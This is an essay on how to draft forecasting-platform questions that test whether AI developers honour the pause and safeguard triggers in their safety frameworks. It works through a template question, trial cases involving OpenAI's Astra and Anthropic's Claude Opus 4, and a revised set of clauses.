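Annulment is fair to forecasters, but it gives the developer influence over which forecasts count. If the condition is that the developer *determines* that a model has reached a threshold, the developer can void the forecast by never making that determination. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has three options after it reviews a model's test results: find that the threshold has been crossed, find that it has not, or recommend deeper research. OpenAI's framework sets no deadline for that research.

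Asking only about cases where the developer determines that its model has reached a threshold can change a forecast a lot. Imagine 100 possible futures in which the model does reach the threshold. In 60 of them the developer makes the determination, and in 48 of those 60 it honours the rule. In the other 40 it avoids the determination and carries on. A perfect forecast for "Will the developer honour the rule, if it makes the determination?" is 80%, because the question excludes those 40 futures. Across all 100, the developer honours the rule in only 48%.

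A determination can also be a sign that a developer's safeguards are ready. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical on the same day it declared the model's safeguards sufficient. If developers tend to make determinations once their safeguards are finished, a high forecast shows little about what they would do with a dangerous model and no safeguards. *Mantic Monday* describes a similar flaw in conditional markets on elections. A good economy may both help the party in power win and continue into its next term, so the market would make that party's policies look better than they are.

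Drafters can reduce both problems by choosing a condition that is harder for the developer to avoid. A public statement by the developer that it "cannot rule out" the threshold is better than a formal determination, and a finding by an outside reviewer is better still.

### The drafting choices

*Systematizing Epistemics*, another LessWrong post, describes two ways to prepare for disputes. A drafter can write the details in advance, or state the general intention and set up a procedure for deciding the details later. Questions about triggers need both, because developers' rules are too loosely worded to leave everything to a resolver and, as *Mantic Monday* points out, nobody can specify every possible state of the world beforehand.

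A question should begin by quoting one rule from one dated version of one framework, using an archived copy that the developer cannot edit. It should also name the framework, because OpenAI has two, and its Frontier Governance Framework has its own procedure for updates.

The event that starts the clock needs equal care, and "determination" is too ambiguous a word for it. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had "determined that Astra may have critical cyber capabilities on August 7". The formal finding that Astra *was* Critical came on 1 September. If a question's clock started when OpenAI "determines" something about the threshold, it would have had two plausible starting dates, 25 days apart. A drafter who uses "cannot rule out" instead should first check that the rule imposes a duty at that level of doubt.

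The question should next list the activities that must stop, including whether internal use is one of them. It also needs a minimum duration, or an afternoon's interruption could count as a pause, and a release condition, or a developer could stop for the minimum period and then resume with nothing fixed. The question must also cover amendments, or it could resolve the same way for a developer that rewrites its rule as for one that obeys it.

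If a question allows only Yes or No, the resolver has to treat every intermediate case as one or the other. The question can instead use the verdicts developed for judging past cases, such as "honoured in part", as its outcomes.

The drafter should rank the evidence as well as name it. On 7 August Axios reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. In its own post that day, OpenAI promised to pause only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements. A resolver who relied on the article alone would have credited OpenAI with a broader promise than it made.

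A question should also allow time for corrections before it resolves, because sources change. According to *Mantic Monday*, Kalshi once settled a market on the size of the Oscars' audience using the New York Times' first figures, but the newspaper published higher ones the next day. In another case, an unapproved edit to a research institute's map led Polymarket to settle a market as if Russian forces had advanced in Ukraine when they had not.

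The people who resolve the question should have no money at stake in it. In a Polymarket market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States, traders who held Yes pushed for a vote while the company's staff were away, and won although the deal had fallen through. Metaculus normally lets only its own administrators resolve questions, and it rejects any that would take them more than about 15 minutes unless the question is important enough. A question about a trigger will nearly always take longer, so it would suit a Resolution Council, a person or group that Metaculus appoints for its most important questions.

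Finally, the question needs a default resolution for when the developer publishes nothing about the decisive fact, which will happen often. Any default favours one side, but that is acceptable if forecasters know the default in advance and every outcome remains possible.

### One complete question

The draft below follows these choices. The words in capitals are for the drafter to fill in.

*If DEVELOPER states before DEADLINE that a model has reached THRESHOLD, or that it cannot rule this out, will it do what RULE requires?*

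1. RULE is a quoted passage from one named framework, in the copy that a public web archive held on the day the question opened.
2. The clock starts on the day (in UTC) when the developer first makes such a statement in public.
3. Within seven days, the developer must stop every activity that RULE names. "Development" means training that changes the weights of the model or of any model built from it. Tests do not count as development.
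4. Internal use counts only if RULE mentions it or bars all use.
5. The stop must last at least 14 days, and until the developer has met the condition that RULE sets for ending it.
6. A later change to RULE does not alter what the developer must do. If its conduct fits only the new text, the outcome is "complied only with an amended rule".
7. The other outcomes are "honoured in full", "honoured in part" and "not honoured".
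8. A panel of three decides by majority 90 days after the clock starts and publishes its reasons. No member may work for a frontier developer, hold a financial interest in one, or have a forecast on the question.
9. The panel relies first on the developer's publications, then on its regulatory and court filings, then on published reviews by outsiders who had inside access. Press reports count only where they quote named people or documents.
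10. If the public evidence leaves a fact open, the panel assumes that the developer did not do what RULE required.
11. If the clock has not started by DEADLINE, the panel annuls the question.

### The trial

**Astra.** Suppose the question had opened on 1 August 2026, with OpenAI's halt rule as RULE. The clock would clearly start on 7 August. Some training of Astra continued, so "honoured in full" would be available only if OpenAI had already specified its standards for a Critical model. The draft's duration requirement causes a further problem. The best-documented stop is OpenAI's hold on its largest training run, but the public record of it covers only the ten days from 18 to 28 August, four days short of the minimum. The hold probably began earlier, but OpenAI published no starting date, and clause 10 requires the panel to assume the worst. The question would therefore resolve as "not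 honoured" because of a missing date and an arbitrary minimum.

**Claude Opus 4.** If a question about Anthropic's required safeguards had opened on 1 May 2025, the clock would have started on 22 May, when Anthropic announced that it could not rule out the need for stronger protections. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that day with protections in place and did not pause anything. Under clauses 3 and 5, Anthropic would fail even on misuse, where it seems to have complied, because the draft treats a pause as the only way to honour a trigger.

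The rule on theft exposes another fault. If the question had opened on 15 May, the archived copy would have contained the standard as Anthropic had narrowed it the day before, and the panel would have had no reason to look at the older wording.

Suppose a question about the AI research threshold had opened on 1 January 2026, using the threshold and duties in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. In February Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the threshold, although it called ruling the threshold out "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed the rule. Its November finding used a different wording and was about the company's overall progress, not a model. The clock would therefore never start, and the panel would annul the question at the end of the year. A forecaster who had correctly predicted that Anthropic would withdraw the rule would get no credit.

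### The revision

| Clause | New wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | The panel considers every version of RULE in force from 90 days before the question opened. If the developer's conduct fits the latest version, and nothing shows that it fits the earlier ones, the outcome is "complied only with an amended rule" | Claude Opus 4 |
| 2 | The statement may concern a model or the developer's work as a whole. It may also come from an outside reviewer who has seen the developer's non-public evidence. A developer's finding that a model falls short does not start the clock, even if the developer calls it uncertain | AI research |
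| 3 and 5 | Within seven days, the developer must either have met the condition that RULE sets for continuing or stop every activity that RULE names until it has. A stop shorter than seven days does not count, unless the developer met the condition sooner | Claude Opus 4 and Astra |
| 7 | "Honoured in part" means that the developer stopped some of the named activities, or put some of the required safeguards in place, but not all. The panel may also choose "cannot be determined" | Astra |
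| 10 | A missing fact rules out "honoured in full" but does not prove a breach | Astra |
| 11 | If the developer removes RULE before the clock starts, the outcome is "withdrawn". If the clock has not started by DEADLINE, it is "never tested" | AI research |

With these changes, the Astra question resolves as "honoured in part". Claude Opus 4 needs a separate question for each rule. The misuse question resolves as "honoured in full", and the theft question resolves as "complied only with an amended rule", whether it opened on 1 May or 15 May. The AI research question resolves as "withdrawn" on 24 February.

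These answers match those a careful judge would give, but that is weak evidence that the wording works, because it was written with these cases in mind. The seven-day threshold, for example, looks right partly because a documented case of ten days meets it. A better reason for choosing seven days is that ordinary technical interruptions seldom last a week, though five or ten days would also be reasonable. A fairer test would use cases the drafter had not studied. Several people or language models could apply the wording to those cases separately, and any disagreement would show where it was still unclear.

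Each case also exposes a weakness that remains:

- The panel would settle the Astra question on 5 November. If OpenAI later published a standard for Critical models dated before 7 August, the right verdict would become "honoured in full", but the forecasters' scores would probably stand. Metaculus corrects a resolution that was wrong on the information available at the time, which would not be true here.
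- For Claude Opus 4, the clock starts on the day of release. Anthropic may have been in breach of its older security standard for some weeks before that, and the question would not cover them. Forecasters would also have had no time to react between the statement and the response.
- The new clause 2 lets a developer stop the clock from starting by issuing doubtful negative findings. Without that sentence, though, the panel would have to decide whether "increasingly difficult" to rule out means "cannot rule out", and the AI research question could resolve as either "withdrawn" or "honoured in part".

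The new clause 11 also removes the need for a separate conditional question, because "never tested" is now one of the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Never tested | 70% |
| Withdrawn | 6% |
| Cannot be determined | 4% |
| Honoured in full | 8% |
| Honoured in part | 6% |
| Complied only with an amended rule | 2% |
| Not honoured | 4% |

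The last four outcomes add up to 20%, the chance that the rule is tested and the panel can judge the result. If that happens, the forecaster puts the chance of "honoured in full" at 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. No forecast is void, and a reader can see separately how likely the forecaster thinks a test is and how far they trust the developer.

The disadvantage is that most of the score will usually depend on the 70%, so forecasters have little reason to think hard about the smaller figures. A conditional pair focuses them on what the developer would do, but it will be annulled more often. The conditional pair is probably better when a model is likely to meet the trigger soon.

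### Precision and triviality

A drafter can remove nearly all doubt about how a question will resolve by asking about something that doesn't matter. "Will OpenAI use the word 'pause' in the title of a blog post before July?" passes the clairvoyance test and takes a minute to settle, but the answer wouldn't show whether the company had honoured a rule. *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways", along with ambiguity, among the ways a question can fail to capture the uncertainty that matters.

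Narrow criteria are also easier to satisfy on purpose. The chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words because people had bet on whether the company would say them. To meet such criteria, a developer could publish a page headed "Critical standard" with almost nothing in it, or stop one unimportant training run for exactly seven days. A good result on a well-known question is useful publicity, so the developer would have a reason to do this even if it did not care about the forecasters' money.

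The best argument for leaving a panel some discretion is that it can refuse to count an empty page. Discretion makes the forecast depend partly on the resolver again, but the effect can be small. In the earlier example, an even chance of a strict or a loose reading turned a 10% forecast into 40%. If good fine print cuts the chance of the loose reading to one in ten, the forecast is 16%. That is still a distortion, but it is small enough to accept in exchange for a question about something important.

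For themes that resist definition, Metaculus recommends asking several specific questions instead of one vague one. For a trigger, three narrow questions could accompany the one that goes to the panel:

- Will the developer announce a date on which it stopped training the model?
- Will it publish a dated document setting out the safeguards that the rule requires?
- Will the public have access to the model within 60 days of the warning?

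Anyone can check the answers in minutes, and they give some protection against a bad panel. If all three indicate compliance but the panel finds a breach, the panel will have to explain why.

Splitting a question can also require too many forecasts. Stael von Holstein and Matheson calculate that three uncertain quantities with three possible outcomes each need only three probability distributions if they are independent, but 13 if each depends on the ones before it. The facts about a trigger nearly always depend on one another, and few volunteers will fill in that many forecasts. Drafting has a similar problem. According to the LessWrong reply, many people would not write questions at all if they had to match Metaculus's precision. The full set of questions is worth the effort for rules that would stop a valuable model, but a single narrow question is enough for most others.
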